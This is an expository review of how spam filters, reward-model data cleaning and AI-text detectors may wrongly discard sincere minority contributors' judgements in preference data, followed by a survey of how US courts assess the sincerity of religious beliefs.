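The filters also narrowed the range of opinion. CrowdTruth rapidly reduced both the standard deviation of the answers and their entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread across the options. Kappa and MACE reduced entropy less, and they reduced the standard deviation only on the survey. Some loss of variation would be welcome if it came from removing people who clicked at random, so Fleisig and colleagues compared the average answer to each question after filtering with the average among people not marked as spam. All three filters eventually widened the gap between the two averages.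 On the survey, the gap changed little until a filter had removed about 5% of contributors, and then grew. On DICES, it grew fastest under CrowdTruth. They advise removing fewer than 5% of contributors based only on their answers.

To find out why the scores did so badly, they replaced the real spammers with artificial ones. All three scores were good at finding spammers who answered at random. Spammers who always gave the most common answer mostly escaped, as the example predicts for someone with an expected agreement of 0.74. MACE caught these perfectly on DICES but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer and anyone who always gave it looked fully competent. Agreement-based filters rely on spammers answering more randomly than sincere people, but most of the real spammers were indistinguishable from everyone else, and the few who stood out gave unusually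 uniform answers.

That finding may be partly circular. *DICES Dataset* lists giving every conversation the same label as one ground for picking out the 19, so their answers would be expected to look uniform. A random clicker who took a plausible amount of time could have escaped notice, and would then count as sincere in the tests. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that the spam labels may contain mistakes, but they could use only these two of the 22 datasets they considered. The owners of most of the others had never recorded who the spammers were or no longer had the data.

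### Whom the DICES researchers removed

Fleisig and colleagues do not break down their filters' mistakes by demographic group. Aroyo and colleagues did not publish a demographic breakdown of the 19 people they removed from DICES, but readers can calculate one from the reported make-up of the 123 people they recruited and the 104 they kept.

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
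| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Gen Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Millennial | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Gen X and older | 31 | 4 | 13% |

The removal rate for men was nearly three times that for women. If gender made no difference, a gap this large would appear about one time in 25, so with several comparisons in the table it is only suggestive. The zero removal rate for Latine contributors could also be due to chance. A given group of 22 would have no removals by chance about 2% of the time, and this could have happened in any of five groups. The other four removal rates by race are almost the same.

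Aroyo and colleagues say they removed people for uniform answers and for working much faster than the others, so these figures are not evidence about agreement-based filters. The figures also don't show whether any of the 19 were sincere. Aroyo and colleagues write that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from noise.

An agreement-based filter could affect different groups. Multiracial contributors agreed with each other significantly less than other groups did on two of the three measures that Aroyo and colleagues used, so such a filter might be more likely to exclude them. The majority is also a doubtful standard in this dataset. Experts labeled 30% of the conversations "unsafe" when most contributors said "safe", and another 4% "safe" when most contributors said "unsafe". A contributor who agreed with the experts on every conversation would therefore have disagreed with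 the majority on about a third of them.

An auditor could run the missing test on the copy of DICES-350 that comes with TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning. It contains the ratings of all 123 contributors along with their age group, gender, race and education, so the auditor could calculate all three scores and compare the groups' removal rates at any cut-off. It has no field for religion, native language or disability, so the auditor could not compare the groups most likely to differ on moral questions. It also does not identify the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues removed.

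### Cleaning with reward models and language models

Some newer methods apply the same idea to single judgements, using a model in place of the other contributors. If the model prefers the answer that the contributor rejected, the developer deletes the comparison or flips the recorded preference. A person can pass every check and remain a contributor while her dissenting judgements disappear.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. It defines cleaning as removing or correcting bad data, including any comparison whose label favours the worse answer. This definition presupposes that one answer is better no matter who is judging.

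One of the methods trains reward models on the dataset itself and then removes the comparisons that fit them worst. Suppose contributors choose between an answer that condemns an act and one that excuses it, and split 26 to 74 as in the first example. A reward model that has learned this split scores the popular answer higher by ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. Judgements for the less popular answer therefore have a gap of −1.05 and are among the first removed. Removing the worst-fitting 20% of comparisons would delete about 62% of the minority group's judgements and 15% of the majority group's. The recorded share favouring the answer that condemns the act would fall from 26% to 7.5%.

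The most consistent method tested was a vote among six public reward models, which deleted any comparison that more than half of them disagreed with. Yeh and Li trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on each of four datasets before and after cleaning. A separate reward model gave the version trained on cleaned data a higher average score on all four, with the largest rise, from 6.32 to 8.48, on PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, rated that version's answers as good as or better than the original's 65% to 77% of the time. Flipping the preference labels usually worked worse than deleting the comparisons. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping the labels that the same vote disagreed with lowered the average score to 3.18.

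Yeh and Li read 50 disputed comparisons from another of the datasets and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Deleting these comparisons is reasonable, but flipping their labels makes no sense, since neither answer is better. But some of the disputed comparisons had correct labels.

The gains do not show that the cleaning spared moral minorities, because models both cleaned the data and graded the results. If reward models share a bias against religious consolation, they will delete our churchgoer's choice and then give higher scores to a chatbot that has learned not to mention God. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones and found strong agreement, but they used only 50 prompts and do not report what the human judges believed. They also state that, without a ground truth, they cannot measure the false-positive rate, which is the wrongful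 removal rate applied to judgements instead of people.

Yeh and Li's results seem to favour much heavier filtering than Fleisig and colleagues recommend. For the two methods in which they varied the amount removed, they put the best rate at 20% to 30% of comparisons, although the scores were uneven and on one dataset the reward-gap method lowered the average reward at every rate they tried. Removing a fifth of the comparisons is also not the same as removing a fifth of the people. Yeh and Li wanted a model that scores well, while Fleisig and colleagues wanted data that still resembled what sincere contributors had said, and a filter can achieve the first without the second.

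Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, cleaned data on a far larger scale, keeping 26 million of the 40 million comparisons they collected. In the first stage, people labelled a small set under a strict protocol, and language models labelled more, guided by similar human-labelled examples. In the second stage, which involved no people, language models made the final decision wherever the best reward model so far disagreed with a comparison's label. A further check kept a comparison only if its original label matched the output of a reward model trained on the human-verified labels and also matched the output of either the language models or the best reward model.

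The best resulting reward model with eight billion parameters or fewer averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The strongest earlier open model, almost nine times the size, averaged 73.8. When Liu and colleagues flipped the labels on some of the 14 million discarded comparisons and added them to the training data, the average rose to 88.6. Flipping evidently does not always work as poorly as it did for Yeh and Li.

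Several of the benchmarks test subjects such as mathematics and code, where answers can be right or wrong. The most relevant benchmark contains 16,000 choices made by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The earlier model scored 64.2 on it, and the new model scored 77.3 without the flipped data and 79.8 with them. This is good evidence that the cleaned data predict people's choices better on average, but an average can hide poor predictions for a small group. If a minority made 5% of the choices and differed from everyone else on a fifth of them, the disputed choices would be 1% of the test. A model that got all of them wrong would lose one point, which is small compared with the new model's 13-point gain without the flipped data.

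Liu and colleagues write that their annotation process "may not fully capture minority preferences" because annotators followed preset guidelines for each comparison instead of giving their own preferences. They add that some discarded comparisons were not wrong and that they did not verify the flipped ones.

They also give a reason to distrust votes among reward models. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a popular ranking, shared a base model or had very similar training data. Yeh and Li chose their six voters from the top of the same ranking. Unless those six models happened to avoid the overlap, their votes may amount to only two or three independent votes.

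Skywork's second stage is weak evidence about human contributors because Liu and colleagues assigned every comparison with an original human label to the first stage. Most second-stage flips therefore presumably reversed another model's label. But Liu and colleagues also tested flipping in the first stage, where it could reverse a person's choice. Our churchgoer's vote for the religious reply would then enter training as a vote for the secular one. If models disputed all 26 dissenting judgements in every 100, deleting them would leave a record of 74 to 0, and flipping them would leave a record of 100 to 0.

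Liu and colleagues could look for signs of group disparities in their own data by checking whether the pipeline discarded or flipped controversial comparisons more often than others. Language models tagged many of the comparisons for how controversial they were. The tags do not record who made each choice, so this check could not show which groups' choices were discarded or flipped.

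## Filters that judge how a moral reason is written

Some projects ask contributors to explain their choices, and developers can filter these explanations too. Community Alignment's vendor had its staff grade them, but software can also do this. An AI-text detector estimates whether a machine wrote the text, and a quality classifier estimates whether it is well written. Most tests of such software use essays, academic manuscripts, web pages or Reddit posts, which tend to be much longer than a reason attached to a rating.

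### Why predictable prose looks machine-made

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity measures how poorly it predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 12 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so their output usually has low perplexity, and many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text.

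People also write predictable text. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) notes that several detectors flagged the Constitution of the United States as AI-generated. Famous documents appear so often in training data that language models can predict them almost word for word. A contributor who justifies a choice by quoting a psalm would presumably be flagged for the same reason.

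Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, explains the error with a ratio:

Λ = p(text | AI) / p(text | human)

A sound test would compare how likely an AI is to write the text with how likely a person is to write it. A detector based on perplexity has only a rough proxy for the first likelihood and doesn't measure the second. Suppose a chatbot and a careful human writer are each ten times as likely to write a certain formal condolence as an ordinary sentence. The ratio of AI likelihood to human likelihood is then the same for both sentences, so the formality is no evidence that a machine wrote the condolence, but the detector still treats it as evidence.

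### Non-native English since 2023

The best-known evidence of bias comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with 5% of the American ones. A developer who removed every essay flagged by at least one detector would have removed 89 of the TOEFL essays (98%), while one who required all seven to agree would have removed 18 (20%).

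When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays a native speaker's vocabulary, the detectors' average false-positive rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the rate rose to 57%. This supports their explanation that a narrow vocabulary makes text predictable. But the samples were small, the two groups wrote for different tasks, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a 2019 model.

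*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. Plagramme flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The disparity was smaller than before, and perplexity no longer explained it, since the detector's scores were almost unrelated to perplexity.

Their main study was in Czech, where the same detector flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of essays by native schoolchildren. Among advanced writers, it flagged none of the 29 non-native essays and one of the 29 native essays. Al Ali and colleagues found that learners of Czech write less predictably than native speakers, probably because Czech has complicated word endings and learners' mistakes are hard for the model to predict. A small vocabulary lowers perplexity and grammatical errors raise it, so the net effect depends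 on the language and the writer's level.

One of the detectors the researchers built themselves seemed at first to be biased, wrongly flagging 48% of the non-native essays and 28% of the native children's. The difference was caused by non-breaking spaces, invisible characters that appeared only in the native children's files. After the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the detector wrongly flagged 58% of the native children's essays. An auditor could also mistake a formatting difference for bias if two groups of contributors typed their reasons on different devices or in different software.

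Smirnov argues that native speakers who write formal English are now the main victims. At its default setting, a detector trained for the study flagged 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students and a third of *New York Times* articles. It readily passed AI text generated at a high temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. Non-native essays and dialect were easier to protect from false flags. However, correcting the grammar of a non-native essay raised its estimated probability of being AI-written by 15 to 21 percentage points, because correct grammar makes text more predictable. If our churchgoer ran her English through a grammar checker before submitting it, she might look more like a machine. ChatGPT had the opposite effect on the TOEFL essays because it enriched their vocabulary, which makes text less predictable.

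Lowering the rate at which detectors wrongly flag human writing usually means missing more AI text. When set to catch 90% of text from AI models it had not been trained on, Smirnov's detector also flagged 69% of formal human writing from an unfamiliar source. The figure was 13% when the human writing came from a familiar source. Across 56 detectors, those that treated formal writers more fairly were usually worse at recognising text from unfamiliar AI models. Developers cannot easily avoid this trade-off, because contributors can use any of dozens of chatbots.

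*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites research in which carefully built detectors showed no bias against non-native writers, but it also warns that detectors perform much worse on short responses. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of fewer than 300 words. Most reasons attached to a rating are probably much shorter than that, so the reassuring results for long essays may not apply to them.

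### The same text before and after editing

Essays by different people differ in topic, purpose and the writer's age as well as in language. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided these differences by comparing each text with an edited version of itself. They obtained 135,389 documents that non-native speakers had sent between 2018 and 2025 to Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. Native-speaking editors had corrected the language while keeping the meaning. About half of the documents were academic papers, and 38% were admissions documents, such as application essays.

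The researchers ran 13 detectors on both versions. They treated the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022 as human-written, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period, and counted every flag on them as a false positive. The table gives the rates for seven of the detectors.

| Detector | What it relies on | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | How predictable the text is | 99.8% | 99.9% |
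| RoBERTa | Training on human and AI text | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Training on human, AI and paraphrased text | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Whether the wording is likelier than close alternatives | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | How predictability varies within the text | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Training on text from many AI models | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | The predictions of two models compared | 0.0% | 0.1% |

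The paper's appendix gives other rates for the same period, such as 76% for the originals under RADAR, but the larger changes go in the same direction.

The author and the content stayed the same, so the editing must have caused the changes. It more than halved wrongful flags under MAGE and raised them by about a quarter under Fast-DetectGPT. More heavily edited texts also tended to have larger drops in their MAGE scores. A developer who switched from one detector to the other could therefore start penalising polished English instead of unpolished English, and an audit of the old filter would be of little use in assessing the new one.

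Park and colleagues had no texts by native writers, so their design cannot show whether non-native writers fare worse than native ones. An edited manuscript is not a substitute, since a native speaker might have organised the argument differently from the start. They also included no texts known to be AI-written, so a detector that never flagged anything would have had a perfect record. Binoculars may come close to never flagging anything. In Smirnov's tests, it caught only 16% of text from unfamiliar AI models, while a trained classifier caught 97% at the same false-alarm rate.

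The rates near 100% are mostly due to the cut-off. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For the log-likelihood detector, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a perplexity of e⁵, or about 148. The human essays that Al Ali and colleagues measured, possibly with a different model, had typical perplexities between about 12 and 32. A cut-off of 148 would therefore flag almost any coherent prose, whoever wrote it. Whether editing raised or lowered the scores does not depend on the cut-off, so that finding is more reliable.

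Instructions can shift scores too. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had AI models write Russian texts on 45 tasks, changing only how the task was worded. After the change, three of four scoring methods rated the texts as less machine-like, while the fourth, a language model acting as judge, rated them as more machine-like. The study also found that removing emphasis markers, without changing any words, changed a confident "machine" verdict to "human". If a vendor gave contributors in one country a stricter template for their reasons, a detector could flag them at a different rate than contributors elsewhere, even if everyone wrote sincerely and unaided.

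### Autism, disability and class

Autistic students and academics have reported being falsely accused of using AI, and diagnostic manuals describe autistic language with words such as "formal" and "repetitive". *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tested whether an AI detector is more likely to mistake autistic people's writing for AI text. It used 59,947 Reddit posts, one per author, from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar kinds of personal stories. OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2.

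| Posts | Autism forums flagged | General forums flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 59,947 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.25 |
| 33,216 posts, each cut to 300 words | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.50 |

The odds ratios come from regressions that adjust for perplexity, sentence length and other features. Posts from the autism forums were shorter, and the detector flags short posts more often, so the second comparison is fairer. That comparison shows a gap of five extra flags per 1,000 posts. Perplexity was about the same in both groups, so more predictable prose does not explain the gap.

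Chambers and Kelley inferred whether people were autistic from the forum they posted in. But relatives also post in autism forums, and many autistic people post elsewhere. Such mislabelling would normally make a real gap look smaller, so Chambers and Kelley suspect the true gap is larger. However, the forums also differ in subject and perhaps in their members' ages, and those differences may explain the detector's results instead. Posts from after 2020 could contain AI text, although a detector built for GPT-2 would probably miss most of it. Results from one old detector are also weak evidence about current ones.

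The RoBERTa detector flagged 93% of the Wordvice originals, but the same detector or a close relative flagged fewer than 2% of Reddit posts. Genre may explain part of the difference, since Smirnov also found that OpenAI's detectors over-flag formal writing. A difference this large could also mean that one of the teams misread the detector's output. If genre is the explanation, whether a contributor writes in a chatty or formal style could affect their chance of being flagged far more than whether they are autistic.

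In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) cover more groups, including students with disabilities and students from poor families. They work for Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly. For one of their four detectors, E5-small, they report a recall of 0.19 for students with disabilities and 0.37 for other students. If recall means the share of human essays that the detector recognises as human, the detector wrongly flags 81% of essays by students with disabilities and 63% of those by other students. If recall means the share of AI essays caught, the figures don't measure wrongful flags.

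Basu and colleagues say they tested only human-written texts, which fits the former meaning. But then every text labelled human would be human, so precision would always be 1, and they report values as low as 0.01. The benchmark's essays are labelled for disability and family income, and may be more useful to an auditor than its published results.

### Fluency scores and "high-quality" writing

Fluency filters often discard text with high perplexity, which a model predicts poorly, because it may be garbled. A developer who also discards text that an AI detector flags for low perplexity keeps only the middle of the range. The next table applies two invented cut-offs to the essays that Al Ali and colleagues measured, treating a perplexity below 10 as machine-made and one above 55 as incoherent. It assumes that the logarithm of perplexity follows a bell curve, as they found it roughly does.

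| Essays | Typical perplexity | Removed as machine-made | Removed as incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, non-native (TOEFL) | 12 | 30% | 0% |
| English, US eighth-graders | 20 | 6% | 1% |
| Czech, non-native | 32 | 2% | 18% |
| Czech, native schoolchildren | 24 | 3% | 5% |

In both languages, filtering removes more non-native writers than native writers, but a different filter is responsible in each. An audit of the AI detector alone would miss this disparity in Czech.

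Other filters learn what good writing is from examples. The developers of GPT-3, for instance, trained a classifier to give higher scores to web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) applied a copy of this classifier to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher, and the scores did not track factual accuracy. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on websites whose owners had described themselves. Some of the quality filters in effect selected by topic, and filters meant to keep English pages wrongly excluded some English from certain parts of the world.

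Developers built these filters to choose web pages for a model's initial training. The complaint about lost vernacular that Zhao and colleagues recorded was not specifically about preference data. Nobody seems to have measured how such a classifier affects the reasons in preference data. A developer who reused one would mark down any contributor whose prose did not resemble the classifier's examples of good writing. A classifier that selects by topic could also favour or penalise reasons because they are religious.

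Training on a broader set of writers may help. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained models to grade middle-school science answers. They found no bias against English learners when the training data included about 1,000 or 30,000 of those students' answers, but saw cause for concern when it included only about 200. These models were learning to reproduce human grades, however. If the vendor's staff mistake unfamiliar moral reasoning for incoherence, a model trained on many of their grades will learn to do so too.

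### Sincere answers in a machine's words

Suppose our churchgoer chooses the religious reply herself, writes her reason in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate it. Another contributor asks a chatbot which reply to choose and pastes in its explanation. Only the first submission expresses a contributor's belief, but a chatbot wrote the English in both.

Detectors handle such text badly. Kirichenko cites a Russian benchmark on which detectors recognised freely generated text with 99% accuracy but machine translations with only 62%. Whether a detector flags the churchgoer may therefore depend largely on chance. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) adds that detectors perform poorly when passages are short or when people and machines have taken turns writing.

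Someone who rewrites a chatbot's draft may still fail the filter. Kirichenko describes an experiment with 81 participants in which people who edited AI drafts moved them towards their own style. But the edited drafts were still closer to the AI's writing than to what the same people wrote unaided, and they resembled one another more than the unaided writing did.

AI writing help is common outside rating work. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, finds growing amounts of AI-assisted text in consumer complaints, where the writer presumably has a real grievance. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* acknowledges that its division of text into human-written and AI-written is too stark.

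Even a perfect detector would not solve the problem, because it would still remove sincere people who had help with wording. Imagine two groups of 1,000 contributors, native speakers and people writing in a second language. In each group, 50 let a chatbot decide for them and everyone else is sincere. Among the sincere, 100 native speakers and 400 second-language writers use a chatbot only to translate or polish their reasons. The detector makes no mistakes about who used AI:

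| | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot made the choice | 50 | 50 |
| Chatbot only helped with wording | 100 | 400 |
| Removed by a perfect detector | 150 | 450 |
| Wrongful removal rate | 100 of 950, or 11% | 400 of 950, or 42% |

The numbers are invented, but the disparity would arise wherever one group needs more help with wording, as dyslexic people or people with little schooling also might.

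There are still good reasons to distrust assisted answers. A chatbot asked to tidy up "it is wrong to leave God out" may return a paragraph about respecting the mourner's beliefs, which is a different and milder claim. If many contributors accept such changes, a developer who trains on their reasons will partly be training a model on views that came from other models. A contributor may also come to believe the chatbot's version. This matters less for her choice between the two replies if she chose before asking for help, but the finished text does not show when she chose.

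## When people judge sincerity: courts, religious claims and credibility

Graders who read the reasons raters give have to guess whether those reasons are sincere, and software that replaces the graders often learns from their decisions. American courts have made similar judgments since the 1940s, ruling on whether conscripts, prisoners and employees really hold the religious or moral beliefs they profess. Claimants have more to gain than raters do, because a court that believes them may excuse them from military service or a prison rule, while raters usually earn the same fee whatever they answer.

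### Whether a belief is held, not whether it is true

In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), prosecutors accused Edna and Donald Ballard, the leaders of a religious movement called "I AM", of mail fraud. The Ballards had raised money by claiming, among other things, that they could heal incurable diseases. The trial judge told the jurors to ignore whether such claims were true and decide only whether the Ballards honestly believed them. The Supreme Court agreed, by five votes to four, that a jury may not judge the truth of a religious doctrine. Courts have since followed the same rule, under which they may ask whether a person holds a belief but not whether the belief is correct.

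Justice Robert Jackson dissented because he doubted that anyone could separate the two questions. People struggle to accept that someone else sincerely believes what they themselves find incredible, so a test of sincerity partly becomes a test of what the judge finds plausible. A grader who thinks it absurd to bring God into a condolence message would likewise struggle to accept that our churchgoer is sincere.

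The military draft produced the next large group of cases. A man who objected to fighting filled in a questionnaire about his beliefs, sometimes gave an interview, and could appeal if his draft board turned him down. In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld the denial of objector status to a Jehovah's Witness who had first asked for exemption as a farmer, offering to help the war effort, and later said he objected even to noncombatant service. The justices thought the change of position cast doubt on his sincerity.

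Two later draft cases extended the test from religion to morality in general. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the Supreme Court asked whether a sincere belief filled the same place in a person's life as belief in God fills for an orthodox believer, and in *Welsh v. United States* (1970), it accepted deeply held ethical principles. Draft boards then had to judge the sincerity of secular moral convictions, which is close to what a grader of moral reasons does.

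In 1971, the Supreme Court reversed the boxer Muhammad Ali's conviction, partly because an appeal board had not explained why it rejected his objection to military service. The Justice Department had advised the board to reject it, but later conceded that his beliefs were religious and sincere. Nobody could tell whether the board had relied on one of the grounds the department had since abandoned. If a developer logs that a contributor failed review but not why, an auditor likewise can't tell whether the decision rested on an invalid reason.

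### The cues judges use

Wang (2023), in *Religion as Disobedience*, lists the signs that legal scholars recommend for judging sincerity: whether claimants have acted consistently, whether they have an ulterior motive, and whether the belief fits their own religious history and the beliefs of their community. Wang argues that the Supreme Court has ruled out most of these since *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), which held that a belief need not be consistent or shared by fellow believers to merit protection. Employers and some judges have still relied on them in recent disputes.

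Judging sincerity by consistency penalises people who fall short of their own standards. Somebody may sincerely believe that God forbids pork and still eat it when hungry. Several courts have accepted this, but some prisons withdraw a religious diet after a set number of lapses. Moral judgements can also look inconsistent when they follow a rule the reader does not know. A contributor who condemns lying but approves a comforting lie to a mourner may belong to a tradition that makes that exception.

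A belief looks suspicious when it appears shortly before it becomes useful, and converts are the people most likely to have a recent belief. The Supreme Court divided over timing and gain in *Ramirez v. Collier* (2022). John Ramirez, who was awaiting execution in Texas, first asked for his pastor to be present and said the pastor need not touch him. After the state agreed, he asked for the pastor to lay hands on him. He could have changed his request to stall, or because he had thought harder about how he wanted to die. Eight justices thought there was ample evidence that he was sincere, while Justice Clarence Thomas saw the new request as the latest move in 18 years of delaying tactics.

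Standing to gain from a belief is weak evidence of insincerity when people can sincerely hold beliefs that benefit them. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Courts Limit Employers' Scrutiny of Religious Beliefs* (2025) reports that rulings from six federal appeals courts have made it riskier for employers to dismiss a religious objection to vaccination as insincere, even when it overlaps with a secular ideology. In preference data, a badly paid contributor who says employers owe their staff more may be entirely sincere, even though they have an interest in the answer.

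Judging sincerity by whether a belief fits a known creed probably harms unfamiliar faiths more than relying on any other cue. The University of Virginia's health system presumptively approved requests for exemption from Covid-19 vaccination from staff who belonged to six "established religions" and examined all other requests more closely, according to a case summary by Bloomberg Law (2026). The employees who sued asked to represent three groups, including one that Ballou (2026) calls the "Disfavored Religions Class" in *Phillips v. Rector and Visitors of the University of Virginia*. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Employment- Class certified in suit over religious exemption from COVID-19 vaccinations* (2026) reports that the judge allowed that group to sue together and refused the other two. He has not yet ruled on whether the policy was unlawful.

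Belonging to a large church does not always help a claimant seem sincere. In *Gardner-Alfred v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (2025), two employees had refused the Covid vaccine on religious grounds. A lower court doubted the sincerity of one of them, a Catholic, partly because her pastor would not sign her exemption form. People without a congregation have no pastor to ask. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found the lower court's reasoning mistaken and revived her case, as Bloomberg Law's *Federal Reserve Workers Covid Shot Religious Bias Suit Revived* explains.

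The other employee lost. She could not give basic details about her religious organisation, and JURIST's *US federal court opens door for employees' 'religious accommodation' vaccination suit* quotes the court as finding her testimony "wholly contradictory, incomplete, and incredible". Her lack of detail may have been a sound cue here, since people who have joined a group can usually describe it. But a sincere believer would also struggle to answer questions about an organisation if their faith has none, or if they know its practices better than its structure.

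Judges also expect claimants to connect the belief to the act. Religion Clause (2025), a blog about law and religion, describes a Chicago Fire Department employee who said that the "gene-altering" aspect of the vaccines violated his beliefs as a Christian. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of his claim because he had not explained how it did so. A contributor who writes only "this is wrong because I am a Christian" also leaves out this connection, and a grader could score the explanation as low quality even though it is true.

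Kansas, by contrast, requires employers to grant religious exemptions from Covid-19 vaccination without asking whether the employee is sincere. Religion Clause reports that the state's supreme court upheld this law by four votes to two in September 2025.

### Which religions win

The main statistics on how religious groups fare in federal court come from one team, whose studies cover three decades of cases. In each study, the researchers counted individual judges' votes, so a three-judge appeal usually contributes three, and used regression to adjust for the type of case and the judge's background.

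*How Traditional and Minority Religions Fare in the Courts* (Sisk, 2005) set out to refute the common view that minority faiths do worse. Claimants won 35.6% of the 1,198 votes it analysed, which came from published decisions from 1986 to 1995. Catholics and Baptists were significantly less likely to win than other Christians. Jews, Native Americans and most other minorities were neither more nor less likely to win. Muslims were a possible exception, since their disadvantage was not significant in the main analysis but was when Sisk analysed trial and appeal courts separately.

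The evidence for the thesis is weaker than the article's tone suggests. The Baptist result is based on 36 votes and the Catholic one on 75. Sisk could not identify the claimant's religion for 229 votes, almost a fifth of the total, and left them out of the comparison. The data also omit unpublished decisions, which judges tend to use for cases they consider routine.

For the next decade, 1996 to 2005, the researchers added unpublished decisions that the legal database Westlaw had summarised. The Catholic and Baptist disadvantage disappeared and a Muslim one emerged. Sisk and Heise (2012), in *Muslims and Religious Liberty in the Era of 9/11*, estimate that a Muslim claimant had a 22% chance of winning a judge's vote and a non-Muslim a 38% chance, with other factors held equal. After adding controls and examining prisoners separately, they rejected the idea that Muslims had simply brought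 weaker claims. They think judges had absorbed a public fear of Islam as a security threat. However, their controls record only broad types of case, and claims of the same type, such as those from prisoners, can vary widely in strength. They also found no clear evidence that Muslims' chances changed after the September 2001 attacks.

Most of the differences shrank in the third decade. Heise and Sisk, in *Approaching Equilibrium in Free Exercise of Religion Cases*, analysed 2,847 votes from 2006 to 2015 and found that claimants won 37.7% of them. The table gives their estimates for the groups that stood out and for Muslims and Baptists.

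| Claimant | Votes | Predicted success | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 23 | 60% | 38% |
| Baptist | 53 | 50% | 38% |
| Native American religions | 137 | 47% | 37% |
| Muslim | 644 | 34% | 39% |
| Orthodox and other non-Reform Jewish | 124 | 25% | 38% |
| No religious affiliation | 161 | 25% | 39% |
| Rastafarian | 51 | 23% | 38% |

The differences for Muslims and Baptists could be due to chance, and the difference for Native American religions is borderline. Catholics did not differ significantly from other Christians. Heise and Sisk conclude that federal courts may be approaching equal treatment, but they caution that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. The estimate for Muslims has a margin of error of about five points, so they could still be at a sizeable disadvantage.

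The smaller groups' results are fragile. Rastafarians did significantly better than others in 1996–2005 and significantly worse in 2006–2015, and Heise and Sisk can't explain the reversal. If three-judge panels cast all 51 votes on Rastafarians' claims, they came from only 17 cases. The result for people with no religious affiliation has a simpler explanation. The law protects religious exercise, and many of these claimants were openly secular. A moral filter modelled on religious-liberty law would reproduce that gap, but *Welsh* shows that courts can assess secular convictions when the law requires it.

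In state courts, by contrast, minority claimants won more often than Christians between 1972 and 2022. *Responsible Religious Freedom* (Earley, 2024) analyzes state decisions on religious freedom from those years. Its abstract gives 750 cases, but its description of the data gives 819, of which 637 name the claimant's religion (348 Christian and 289 from minority faiths). After 1990, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Employment Division v. Smith* that governments need not specially justify neutral laws that happen to burden religion, success fell by 46% for minorities and 31% for Christians.

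Earley attributes much of the decline to judges deferring more to governments. Claimants won 36% of cases in which the court demanded a justification and 8% of those in which it deferred. But the share of cases in which courts demanded a justification fell by almost the same proportion in both groups, 42% for minorities and 40% for the majority. The change of legal test therefore does not easily explain why the decline was larger for minorities. Earley also acknowledges that the cases before and after 1990 may differ in other ways.

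### What success rates hide

None of these studies measures sincerity separately. To win, a claimant must usually convince the court that the belief is sincere and that the rule seriously burdens it, and then the government must fail to justify the rule. The chance of winning is therefore roughly

P(win) = P(found sincere) × P(win on the other points, if found sincere)

Wang tried to isolate the first term. The study covers federal appeals under two statutes that protect religious practice, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 and a 2000 law covering prisoners and land use. It counts only the 291 cases up to June 2022 that reached a conclusion about sincerity. Judges found the claimant sincere in 270 of them, or 93%, but courts seldom test sincerity rigorously, and often these judges did not examine it at all because the government had not disputed it.

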